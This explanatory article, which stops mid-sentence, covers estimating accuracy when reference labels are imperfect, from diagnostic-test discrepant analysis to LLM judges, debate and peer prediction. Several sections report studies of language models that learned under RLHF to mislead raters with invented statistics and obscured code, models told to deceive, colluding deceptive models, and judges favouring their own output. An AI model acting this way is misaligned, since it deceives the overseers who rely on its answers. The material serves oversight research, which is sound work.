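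*Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) illustrates the problem using chlamydia tests on 324 patients in China and Taiwan. The old test, cell culture, almost never gives a false positive but misses some infections. A new antigen test disagreed with it on ten samples, and PCR, a DNA test, was then used to settle them. PCR matched the new test on five samples and culture on the other five, so it gave no reason to prefer either. Yet the corrections raised the new test's estimated sensitivity from 87.0% to 92.3% and its estimated specificity, the share of uninfected patients it correctly clears, from 97.7% to 99.0%.

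### Settling disputes with a coin

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical tests. According to the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), even a coin toss in place of the judge would raise the apparent agreement between two tests. Suppose a laboratory runs an old and a new test on 1,000 samples and they disagree on 40. For each of the 40, someone tosses a coin and records the winner's result as the truth. On average, this happens:

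| | Before the coin tosses | After the coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 80 | 90 |
| Only the new test positive | 20 | 10 |
| Only the old test positive | 20 | 10 |
| Both negative | 880 | 890 |
| New test's apparent sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| New test's apparent specificity | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| Agreement | 96% | 98% |

If the coin favors the new test, the laboratory changes the old result to match; otherwise it changes nothing. Nobody re-examines the 960 samples on which the tests agreed, so any mistakes the tests share go undetected. Agreement can therefore rise but not fall, and tossing again for the remaining 20 disputes would raise it to 99%.

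Even a perfect judge who reviews only the disputed cases will miss errors that both sides share. In an example from the FDA, two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, and a perfect judge finds the new test right in eight of the nine disputes. Correcting the old test's results in those eight cases raises agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, as if the new test had made only one mistake. It actually made eight, because both tests were wrong about seven of the patients they agreed on. Six of those seven were missed cases, so the new test's sensitivity appears to be 97.8% when it is really 86.3%.

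### Which is better, and how good either one is

The nine disputes were still enough to show that the new test was more accurate, since it was wrong in one of them and the old test was wrong in eight. Adding the seven shared mistakes brings the totals to 8 and 15, which leaves the gap at seven patients. But someone who saw only the disputes couldn't tell whether the new test makes an eighth as many mistakes as the old one or about half as many.

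When a policy and its labels disagree on yes-or-no questions, whichever is right in most of the disputes is more accurate overall, if the judge is sound and at least on cases like those in the study. A policy that finds more fractures but also raises more false alarms might be more accurate than the labels in an emergency department and less accurate in routine screening, where fractures are rare.

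Establishing how accurate either one is requires a random sample of agreed cases too. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, explain how to do this without judging everything. They divide the samples into four groups by the results of the two tests, judge a random selection from each group, and scale the results up to the group's full size. In their invented example, a perfect judge examines 200 samples from each group:

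| New test | Old test | Samples in group | Infected, among those judged | Estimated infected in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 95% | 1,710 |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 40% | 240 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 15% | 60 |

The new test detected 1,950 of an estimated 2,040 infections, a sensitivity of 95.6%. Comparing it with the old test alone would have given 90%. Discrepant analysis would have given 98.6%, because it assumes that all 1,800 double positives are infected and none of the 400 double negatives are. The design needs 800 judgments, while judging samples without first sorting them into groups would take about 1,450 for the same precision.

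Shared mistakes can be rare, so a small sample of agreed cases may miss them. If a judge checks 200 agreed cases and finds no errors, as many as 1.5% of all agreed cases could still be wrong, at the 95% confidence level.

Discrepant analysis sometimes gives estimates closer to the truth than the uncorrected figures. Subtil and colleagues found it preferable to the alternatives in some scenarios. An imperfect reference often makes a good test look worse than it is, and the one-way corrections make it look better, so the two biases can partly cancel. But the disputed cases alone aren't enough to determine how large either bias is.

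### What the FDA recommends

When a manufacturer can compare a new test only with an imperfect one, the FDA recommends, in nonbinding guidance, publishing the original four counts without corrections from discrepant analysis. The manufacturer should report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity, since two tests can agree and both be wrong. The FDA also advises against discarding unclear results and against any reference procedure that depends on the new test's own result. To estimate sensitivity or specificity by adjudication, the manufacturer should use the best available method and apply it to at least some of the cases where the tests agree. Repeating either of the original tests on the disputed samples provides no useful information.

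Even the agreement figures depend on the share of patients who are sick. When the FDA lowers that share from 23% to 7% in its example, positive agreement falls from 90.9% to 76.8%, although both tests perform exactly as before in sick patients and in healthy ones.

Some laboratories still retest only the disputed samples. *Evaluation of the QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes 21 disputed results from a new test for brain infections. Seven samples had too little material left for more testing, so the researchers kept the original result. They reclassified nine of the 21 in the new test's favor.

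### When the judge makes mistakes

On yes-or-no questions, even a fairly inaccurate judge can pick the right winner. Let $q$ be the share of disputed cases in which the policy is right, and $h$ the judge's error rate. If the judge is equally likely to err whichever side is right, the judge will favor the policy in a share

$$s = q(1-h) + (1-q)h = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2h)\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

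of the disputes. As long as $h$ is below one half, $s$ is above one half exactly when $q$ is. If the policy is right in 60 of 100 disputes and the judge errs 20% of the time, the judge will favor the policy in about 48 + 8 = 56. The policy's lead shrinks, but the winner stays the same.

A judge who shares the policy's errors can reverse the result. Suppose that in 100 disputes about X-rays, the policy is right in 40 and the labels are right in 60. The judge errs in 10% of the first group but in 40% of the second, because the same harmless extra bones mislead both judge and policy. The judge then favors the policy in 36 + 24 = 60 disputes, so the policy wrongly appears more accurate than the labels, even though the judge is right 72% of the time. A judge can also be biased toward the labels, for example if the judge trained with the labelers and overlooks the same faint fractures. An AI judge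 that resembles the policy may likewise share its errors.

The FDA holds that anything less than a reference standard is of little or no use as a judge, which is a stricter requirement than the formula's. That seems too strict if the judge's errors are independent, but the disputed cases can't confirm that they are. One check is to give the judge X-rays that a CT scan has already settled, half where the policy was wrong and half where the label was wrong. A judge who does much worse on the cases the policy got wrong shares the policy's errors.

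Judging cases where the policy and the label agree requires a more accurate judge than judging disputed cases. If 1% of agreed answers are wrong and the judge errs independently 5% of the time, the judge will reject 5.9% of them, mostly by mistake. So a judge accurate enough to settle disputed cases may be too inaccurate to measure how often the policy and the label are both wrong.

### How large a majority is enough

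With few disputes, a majority may be luck. The sign test measures this by supposing that the policy and the labels are equally likely to be right in each dispute, like the two sides of a coin. The probability that the policy wins exactly $k$ of $n$ disputes is then

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^n}$$

For 100 disputes, the policy would win 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Adding up the probabilities gives the chance that one side or the other would get a majority at least as large as the one observed:

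| Result of 100 disputes | Chance of so large a majority by luck |
|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 37% |
| 60 to 40 | 5.7% |
| 61 to 39 | 3.5% |
| 65 to 35 | 0.4% |

The policy needs at least 61 wins in 100 disputes to meet the usual 5% threshold. If it is right in 60% of disputes, it will reach 61 wins only 46% of the time. Detecting its lead 80% of the time takes about 200 disputes. If the judge errs 20% of the time, the policy's expected share of wins falls to 56%, and the number of disputes needed rises to about 540.

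The test assumes that disputes are independent, so ten X-rays of one patient shouldn't count as ten disputes. It also gives every win the same weight, even if a missed fracture does more harm than a false alarm.

### How to run the review

Before seeing the disputes, a team should decide what counts as a fracture, how many cases to judge, what to do when judges disagree, and how much each kind of mistake matters. If it decides afterward, it can choose, even without meaning to, the definition that favors its policy. When experts build a reference standard, the FDA recommends that they do so independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a specimen.

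A judge should also have better evidence than the labelers had. For infections, *Clinically Adjudicated Reference Standards for Evaluation of Infectious Diseases Diagnostics* (2023) suggests assessing several pieces of clinical information together, as doctors do, when no single test or fixed combination is accurate enough. For a suspected fracture, the evidence might include a CT scan, a physical examination and later X-rays, but it should not include the policy's output.

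Judges who know which answer came from the policy may favor or distrust it. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts label sentences on which language models disagreed. The experts don't see the models' answers or the label that led the researchers to select the sentence, so neither can steer them toward a particular answer. They may choose any label but must explain their choice.

Judges who can't see the policy's answer may overlook something it detected. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) could see the model's answers when they reviewed 676 apparent mistakes by an image classifier. In one picture, the model had identified a yellow car as a taxi, though nothing but its color suggested one. The reviewers worked out the city from a bridge in the background, then found photographs of its taxis with the same car model and style of license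 plate. They might not have looked without the model's answer. A compromise is to have judges answer on their own first, then show them the label and the policy's answer in random order, without saying which is which, and record any change of mind.

Agreed cases should be mixed with the disputed ones in random order. They provide the sample needed to estimate accuracy, and they keep judges from assuming something is wrong with every case. If judges see two answers for each disputed case, an agreed case with only one would stand out, so the team can add a plausible wrong answer to it.

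Finally, besides "policy" and "label", the judges need the verdicts "both acceptable", "neither" and "can't tell". In the study by Vasudevan and colleagues, one image had the label "tape player" and the model answered "cassette", which also fit. Forcing a choice between them would wrongly count one as an error. Of the 676 apparent mistakes in the study, 298 turned out to be correct or unclear, or to have a faulty label. The sign test leaves out cases given these three verdicts, but the team should report how many there were, since a policy that mostly differs from its labels in harmless ways is neither improving nor drifting.

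### Estimates without a trusted judge

When no available judge is clearly better than the policy and the labels, one option is a composite reference, a fixed rule that combines several imperfect tests but never uses the one under study. For the chlamydia data, Alonzo and Pepe count a patient as infected if either culture or PCR is positive. This requires running PCR on the 294 samples that were negative on both culture and the new test, and two of them were positive. By this rule, the new test found 24 of 29 infections, a sensitivity of 82.8%, compared with 92.3% from discrepant analysis. If nine of the 294 had been positive, its sensitivity would have been 66.7%. Specificity was 99.0% by both methods, since two extra infections hardly affect a group of almost 300 healthy patients.

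Testing a random half of the double negatives would have increased the standard error of the sensitivity estimate by only about 15%. However, a composite's definition of a positive case may not match the truth. Counting a case as positive if any test is positive combines the false alarms of all the tests, while requiring every test to be positive combines their misses. For X-rays, a team might count a fracture if either of two radiologists reports one, provided neither has seen the policy's answer.

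Latent class models go further and estimate the error rate of every test or labeler without any reference. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published an influential version in 1979, for cases where several people label the same items. It works by repetition:

1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each labeler's error rates by comparing their labels with the guesses.
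3. Recalculate the probability of each possible true answer, giving more weight to the more reliable labelers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

For a yes-or-no question, step 3 calculates the probability that the true answer is yes as

$$w = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated share of cases where the answer is yes, $a$ is the probability of the observed labels if the answer is yes, and $b$ is their probability if the answer is no. The method calculates $a$ and $b$ by multiplying the probabilities of the individual labels, which is valid only if the labelers err independently.

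Hui and Walter (1980) showed how to estimate accuracy with just two tests by using two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Two tests on one population give three independent frequencies, too few to determine five unknowns (the share of sick patients and each test's sensitivity and specificity). A second population adds three frequencies but only one unknown, its own share of sick patients, which makes six frequencies and six unknowns. The method assumes that each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations. It also assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which Hawkins and colleagues call highly questionable in most cases.

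Alonzo and Pepe give an example in which tests share errors. Half of the patients are infected, and three tests each detect 80% of infections without any false alarms. But all three miss the same patients, so 40% of patients test positive on everything and 60% test negative on everything. A patient with three negative results has a 16.7% chance of infection. If we use the correct error rates but assume the tests err independently, the formula gives $0.5 \times 0.2^3 / (0.5 \times 0.2^3 + 0.5)$, or 0.8%. If the method also estimates the error rates, a 40% infection rate and three flawless tests fit the data perfectly.

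Assuming independence is a serious weakness when a policy is compared with the labels it was trained on. Suppose a policy copies one radiologist exactly, and a second, better radiologist reads the same X-rays. A model that treats the three as independent can fit the data perfectly by estimating that the policy and the first radiologist are always right. Every disagreement then counts as an error by the second radiologist, even when that radiologist found a fracture the other two missed.

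More complex models allow for shared errors but need assumptions about which errors are shared. The FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different estimates, so it recommends reporting results from several models. If those results differ on whether the policy is better than its labels, the data are not enough to settle the question.

### Language models against benchmark labels

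Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, counted how often language models were right when they disagreed with a benchmark's labels. The labels marked whether a short text was consistent with its source. In one example, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text read "She is the nominee in 2016." The benchmark labeled the text inconsistent, but the models judged it consistent.

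The researchers combined the answers of four models, including GPT-4, on 160 examples from each of four datasets. Two of the paper's authors then judged the disputed examples in shuffled order, without seeing the labels or the models' answers. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Dataset | Disputed | Models right | Labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 63 | 27 | 36 |
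| BEGIN (dialogue) | 55 | 34 | 21 |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 28 | 13 | 15 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 36 | 10 | 26 |
| All four | 182 | 84 | 98 |

The models were right in 46% of disputes. The two judges labeled 222 examples in all, so some of the 84 wrong labels may lie outside these disputes, which would lower the models' share. By the sign test, the gap between the models and the labels could easily be luck, both overall and in every dataset except PAWS, where the labels were clearly right more often. When the models' confidence exceeded 95%, however, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. The judges agreed on 76% of examples before discussing them and on 93% afterward, so some of these cases were hard even for them.

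Nahum and colleagues then rescored nine models on the corrected labels. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, and it moved from third place to first. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on the datasets' original labels, fell from 76% to 73% and from second place to eighth. It may well have learned some of the labelers' mistakes. But the researchers corrected the labels by discrepant analysis, which means they assumed a label was right whenever the language models agreed with it. DeBERTa-v3 was therefore marked wrong whenever it was right but the language models and the label were both wrong. Judging a random sample of the 458 examples where the language models agreed with the label would show how much this affected the ranking.

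## What to do when the judges know less than the policy

A judge with better evidence or more skill than the labelers can settle a disputed case. Sometimes no such judge is available. Perhaps nobody knows whether an unusual Go move was good, or a reviewer with ten minutes might not be able to tell whether a long program works. Weak judges can still pick the better side if their errors are as likely to favor the labels as the policy. But a policy trained to win approval may learn to give wrong answers that look right, and then the judges' errors mostly favor the policy.

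### Raters who approved wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues compared small language models before and after reward training on two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests, but it counted as correct only if it passed a much larger set of tests, 34 on average. The raters judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model wrote them.

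For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of arguments about such passages and the other on users' choices between replies on the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
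|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong. Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments, and with the Chatbot Arena reward it fell by 1.8 points. In the first row, the raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

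The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain their mistakes. But the trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations, and its faulty programs were harder to read. One of these programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the base model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. When the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, the model improved at the task and misled raters far less often when it was wrong.

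Other researchers later examined the code and found that the training software had cut each story to 482 tokens (pieces of words). The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so the policy saw too little text to answer most questions. The reward models saw none of the story. Since neither the policy nor the reward models could tell which answer was right, persuasive writing was the main way to earn reward. When the researchers reran the original training, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

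They then repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with the full story, a newer language model that could read it, and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they hid the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower than with the full story, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the original result.

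Wen and colleagues replied that training software commonly truncates text, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long article. The second point is reasonable for the reward model, but few developers would knowingly hide the text from a policy that has to answer questions about it.

The reanalysis did not repeat the human study, the first reward or the programming experiment, where the length limit cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. So it remains true that people with the full passage in front of them approved more wrong answers after this training. The study is weak evidence that ordinary training on human feedback has the same effect, because the policy had little chance to learn anything but persuasion. A rater's error rate depends on which policy's answers the rater is checking, so a rate measured on the base policy may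 not hold when settling disputes about the trained one.

### How much an AI judge can save

Since human checking is slow, many teams have one language model grade another. A small number of true labels can correct for the judge's bias. Suppose an AI judge accepts 88% of a policy's answers to 10,000 questions. People then check a random 200 of those answers and find that only 84% are right, though the judge accepted 90% of them. The judge's acceptance rate was six points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 82%. The corrected estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, but its precision depends on the number of true labels.

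Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how many true labels such methods can save. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth about the policy's answers. For the same precision,

$$\frac{\text{true labels needed with the judge}}{\text{true labels needed without it}} \ge 1 - \rho^2$$

If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the policy's answers, $\rho^2$ is provably at most one half. Even an unlimited number of verdicts then reduces the number of true labels needed by at most half.

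Suppose a policy answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and three judges are each right about 950 of those answers:

| Judge | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | True labels needed to match 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 0 | 526 |
| Balanced | 25 | 25 | 776 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 50 | 1,000 |

The policy makes so few mistakes that a judge with the same accuracy can't single them out. Even the strict judge raises 50 false alarms while catching all 50 mistakes. The table also shows why accuracy is a poor guide to a judge's value, since all three judges are 95% accurate.

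In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on general-knowledge questions and chat, using a model as a judge cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. The theorem covers unbiased methods that use only yes-or-no verdicts, and the limit loosens slightly if the judge gives graded scores. The theorem doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

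Accepting a little bias in an estimate can also reduce its overall error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's error rates together with the policy's failure rate, and uses the human labels to keep those error rates within a plausible range. This lowered the mean squared error of the estimate by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. Treating the judge's confident and hesitant verdicts separately lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

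Without true labels, grading policies by how often they match an AI judge has the same weakness as grading them against faulty labels, and it can even rank them backward. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking always reverses on yes-or-no questions if every policy is right wherever the judge is right, because a policy then disagrees with the judge only when the judge is wrong, so more accurate policies match it less often. Real models don't fully meet this condition, but when the researchers used Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of a general-knowledge test, to grade the ten best models on that test, the ranking changed substantially.

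### Judges that make the same mistakes

As with labelers, adding more AI judges doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose three judges each err 20% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is wrong only 1.5% of the time. If half of each judge's errors instead come from cases that fool all three, and the rest are independent, a unanimous verdict is wrong 14% of the time.

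Language models share errors, and better models seem to share more of them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how much more similar models' answers are than their accuracy would produce by chance, and reports a strong positive correlation between this similarity and capability. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) counts how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This happened substantially more often with accurate models and with models that shared a developer or underlying architecture. Choosing a judge from another company should therefore help, but the most capable judges may still share the policy's errors.

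A different type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of grader. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Some of these "errors" may be faults in the labels, since the paper lists disagreement among the human raters and unstated grading conventions as possible causes. So when several AI judges agree with a policy over its labels, their agreement doesn't show whether they are right or share a misconception.

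*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges whose errors are correlated, but none of the fixed rules it tests for combining verdicts works best for every pattern of shared errors. Learning the pattern also requires cases with known answers, which may be easier than the disputed ones.

Judges may also favor their own work. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading models met the standard for employees on any task in the November 2026 round. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that preference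 would decide too many disputes in its own favor. Hiding who wrote each answer may not help if the judge finds its own way of writing or reasoning more convincing.

### Why the training judge should not grade the result

If a judge's verdicts served as the reward, training has already rewarded the policy for wrong answers that the judge accepted. Suppose the judge accepts every right answer and, before training, 5% of the policy's wrong ones. A policy that is right 60% of the time then scores 62%. If the policy is still right 60% of the time after training, but the judge now accepts half of its wrong answers, its score rises to 80%.

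Correcting the score with the judge's old error rate would give 79%, which is hardly better. A correction works only if people label a sample of the trained policy's own answers. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that if the evaluator keeps learning too, it and the policy can adapt to each other while performance on independent measures stagnates or falls.

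A second AI judge that wasn't used in training is a better choice than the one that was, but it may miss the same errors. It also stops being independent once a team uses its scores to decide which version of the policy to keep. So the team should hold back at least one source of evidence, such as a set of expert judgments or hidden tests, until training and model selection are finished.

### Debate

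A judge who can't assess an answer may still be able to assess arguments about it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two copies of a language model argue for opposite answers to a question about a story. The judge had not read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with the debate and 60% without it. Language-model judges did so 76% of the time with the debate and 48% without it.

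The debaters here had information the judge would have understood at once from reading the story. Debate may help less when the judge lacks skill instead. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, found that judges who lacked the text did better with debate than when answering alone. Results were mixed on tasks where the judge and debaters had the same information.

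For disputed cases, one debater could defend the policy's answer and another the label. The judge would then hear an opponent's response to a misleading argument, which the raters in the study by Wen and colleagues never did. Debate works only if the losing side can point to a flaw that the judge is able to check. A judge can check a short quotation but may not be able to check an intuition about a Go position.

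### Peer prediction

Peer prediction doesn't ask anyone which answer is right. The method comes from research on getting honest reports from people when nobody can check them, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Two models answer the same question, and a third, called the expert, estimates how likely the second model's answer is. It does so once without seeing the first model's answer and once after seeing it. The first model's score is

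$$\log P(\text{second answer} \mid \text{first answer}) - \log P(\text{second answer})$$

The score is 0.69 if the first answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.4, and −0.69 if it lowers the estimate to 0.1. The models take turns in the two roles, and the program adds up the scores. The idea is that someone who has solved a problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so a knowledgeable answer helps predict even mistaken ones.

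When all the models share the same beliefs about how answers relate to one another, a theorem shows that no model can gain under this method by being dishonest if the others are honest, and that no other stable arrangement rewards any of them more. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for models with differing beliefs, but this version requires many participants and many experts.

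In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters was trained to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then trained to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It worked better than rewarding the model with the direct verdicts of a judge 50 times the expert's size.

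The method also helped detect deception. The researchers told one copy of a model to answer honestly and another to deceive. With an expert of 0.36 billion parameters, the honest copy scored higher on 72% to 80% of questions when the participants had 3 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that a weak expert does well because it can't solve the problem itself and relies more on the answer it sees, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more. But with an expert of 3 billion parameters, the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on only 44% of questions.

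Telling right answers from wrong ones was harder. The best expert's scores had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy.

The theorem doesn't rule out collusion. In a group of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models outscored honest ones once two of the four were deceptive. With the 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest models still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed with three. A shared misconception could have the same effect without any intent to deceive, since an answer that repeats a common mistake helps predict what the others will say. This is a serious limitation for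 judging departures from human labels, because a policy that corrects a mistake everyone else makes may get little credit.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

For some questions, no one person knows enough to pick the right answer, but many people can each rule out some of the wrong ones. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a policy's accuracy from such partial answers.

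Suppose each question has $K$ possible answers and a specialist for each one. For every question, the team picks a specialist at random and asks whether the specialist's own option is correct. A "yes" gives the full answer. A "no" rules out one wrong option, chosen at random from the $K-1$ wrong ones. A policy that answers correctly never picks the ruled-out option, while one that answers wrongly picks it with probability $1/(K-1)$. If the policy avoids the ruled-out option in a share $q$ of questions, its accuracy is therefore

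$$(K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

If each question has four options, a policy that avoids the ruled-out option 95% of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85, or 85%. A team can apply the same formula to the human labels and compare the two accuracies, even if nobody can answer any of the questions in full.

The estimate needs more data because each "no" carries less information than a full answer. Matching the precision of one full answer takes $1 + (K-2)/a$ "no" labels, where $a$ is the policy's accuracy. That is about 3.4 in the example, and 71 for a policy that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options.

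Yin and colleagues tested the formula on existing benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, a small OpenAI model scored 78.0% with full answers. Three estimates from 300 "no" labels each averaged 77.0%, but they had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Adding a larger number of "no" labels to 300 full answers reduced the typical error from 2.4 points to 1.8. The researchers also used the estimated accuracy as the score in an automatic search for better ways of combining language models, and the results beat hand-designed systems on all three benchmarks they tried. (They reported the better of two versions of the score, which probably flatters the method a little.)

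No specialists took part. The researchers generated the "no" labels from the known answers, so the labels contained no mistakes. Real specialists will sometimes rule out the correct option, and the formula magnifies these errors. With four options, if 2% of the "no" labels reject the right answer, the estimate falls by six points for a policy that correctly disagrees with those labels.

### Contradictions between answers

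Judges who can't tell which answer is right can sometimes still tell that two answers contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for such contradictions in capable systems. A chess engine stronger than any human gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would get worse over time, although a record can only stand or improve.

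Contradictions set a minimum on the error rate. Suppose we show a policy 100 chess positions, each paired with the same position with the colors swapped, and ask each time whether the player to move is winning. If the answers differ in 12 pairs, one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 12 of the 200 answers, or 6%, are wrong. The true figure could be far higher, because both answers may be wrong in any of the other 88 pairs. Similarly, a program that reported no fracture on every X-ray would miss every fracture, but it would never give contradictory answers when someone shifted or brightened an image.

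A consistency check can therefore prove that there is an error, but not that an answer is correct. It also can't show that a policy is better than its labels. If the labelers contradict themselves in 20 pairs and the policy in 12, those are only minimum error counts, and the policy could still make more mistakes. A policy rewarded for consistency can also pass the check by repeating the same wrong answer.

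The checks are most useful for finding cases to investigate. If a policy disagrees with the label on an X-ray but agrees with it on a slightly brighter copy, the disagreement deserves little trust until someone finds other evidence for it. If the policy disagrees with the label on both copies, it may still be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't depend on that change in brightness.

### Answers that are easy to check

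For some problems, checking an answer takes far less skill than finding one. The Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, concerns maps built from polynomials that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. It held that if a determinant calculated from such a map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can reverse the original. In 2026, the AI model Fable helped find a counterexample that refuted the conjecture in three or more dimensions.

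A reader can check a counterexample of this kind without knowing how the model found it. The reader expands the determinant to confirm that it is constant, then finds two different inputs that give the same output, which means no map can recover the original input. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. This check would refute the conjecture even if thousands of mathematicians had labeled it "true".

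When a policy's output can be checked mechanically, as when tests are run on a program, the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved is no obstacle, because the checker can be much more reliable than the policy. But somebody has to state exactly what counts as success, and the check covers only that statement. A program that passes every test may still fail on an input that no test includes. For a treatment plan or a translated poem, it may be impossible to define success precisely enough to check.

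### Teaching the policy's ideas to experts

Experts who can't judge a policy's answers might be able to learn enough from the policy to do so. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal activations for patterns that influenced its choice of move. They kept patterns that were rare in human games and that another neural network could learn from example positions, reasoning that people would have little use for an idea that can't be taught.

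Four grandmasters first tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, without a verbal explanation, and all four did better on new positions. So some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar moves followed patterns that experts could learn from examples, unlike random mistakes.

The study tested only four players, and practice may account for part of their gain. It also counted a move as right if AlphaZero preferred it, so it measured whether the grandmasters had learned to predict the program. People can learn to predict a systematic mistake just as well as a good idea. An expert who comes to share a policy's view may have learned something true or may have been persuaded, as the raters were by invented statistics. In chess, researchers can find out by having the players use the idea against strong opponents and checking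 whether they win more often.

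## Checking departures against what happens afterwards

Even when no expert can judge a disputed answer, people may be able to observe its consequences. For example, a patient recovers or dies, a defendant comes to court or doesn't, and a car arrives or crashes. These outcomes don't depend on what the labeler knew, so they can show that either the label or the policy was wrong.

The records contain only what followed the human's decision. If a doctor gave fluid and the policy would have given a drug, we know how the patient did after the fluid but can only estimate how the patient would have done after the drug. Estimating a new policy's results from records of someone else's decisions is called off-policy evaluation.

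### Reweighting old records

Doctors don't all treat alike, so some patients will have received what the policy recommends anyway. Importance sampling estimates the policy's results from those patients and gives each one more weight the less often doctors choose that treatment. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic estimate as

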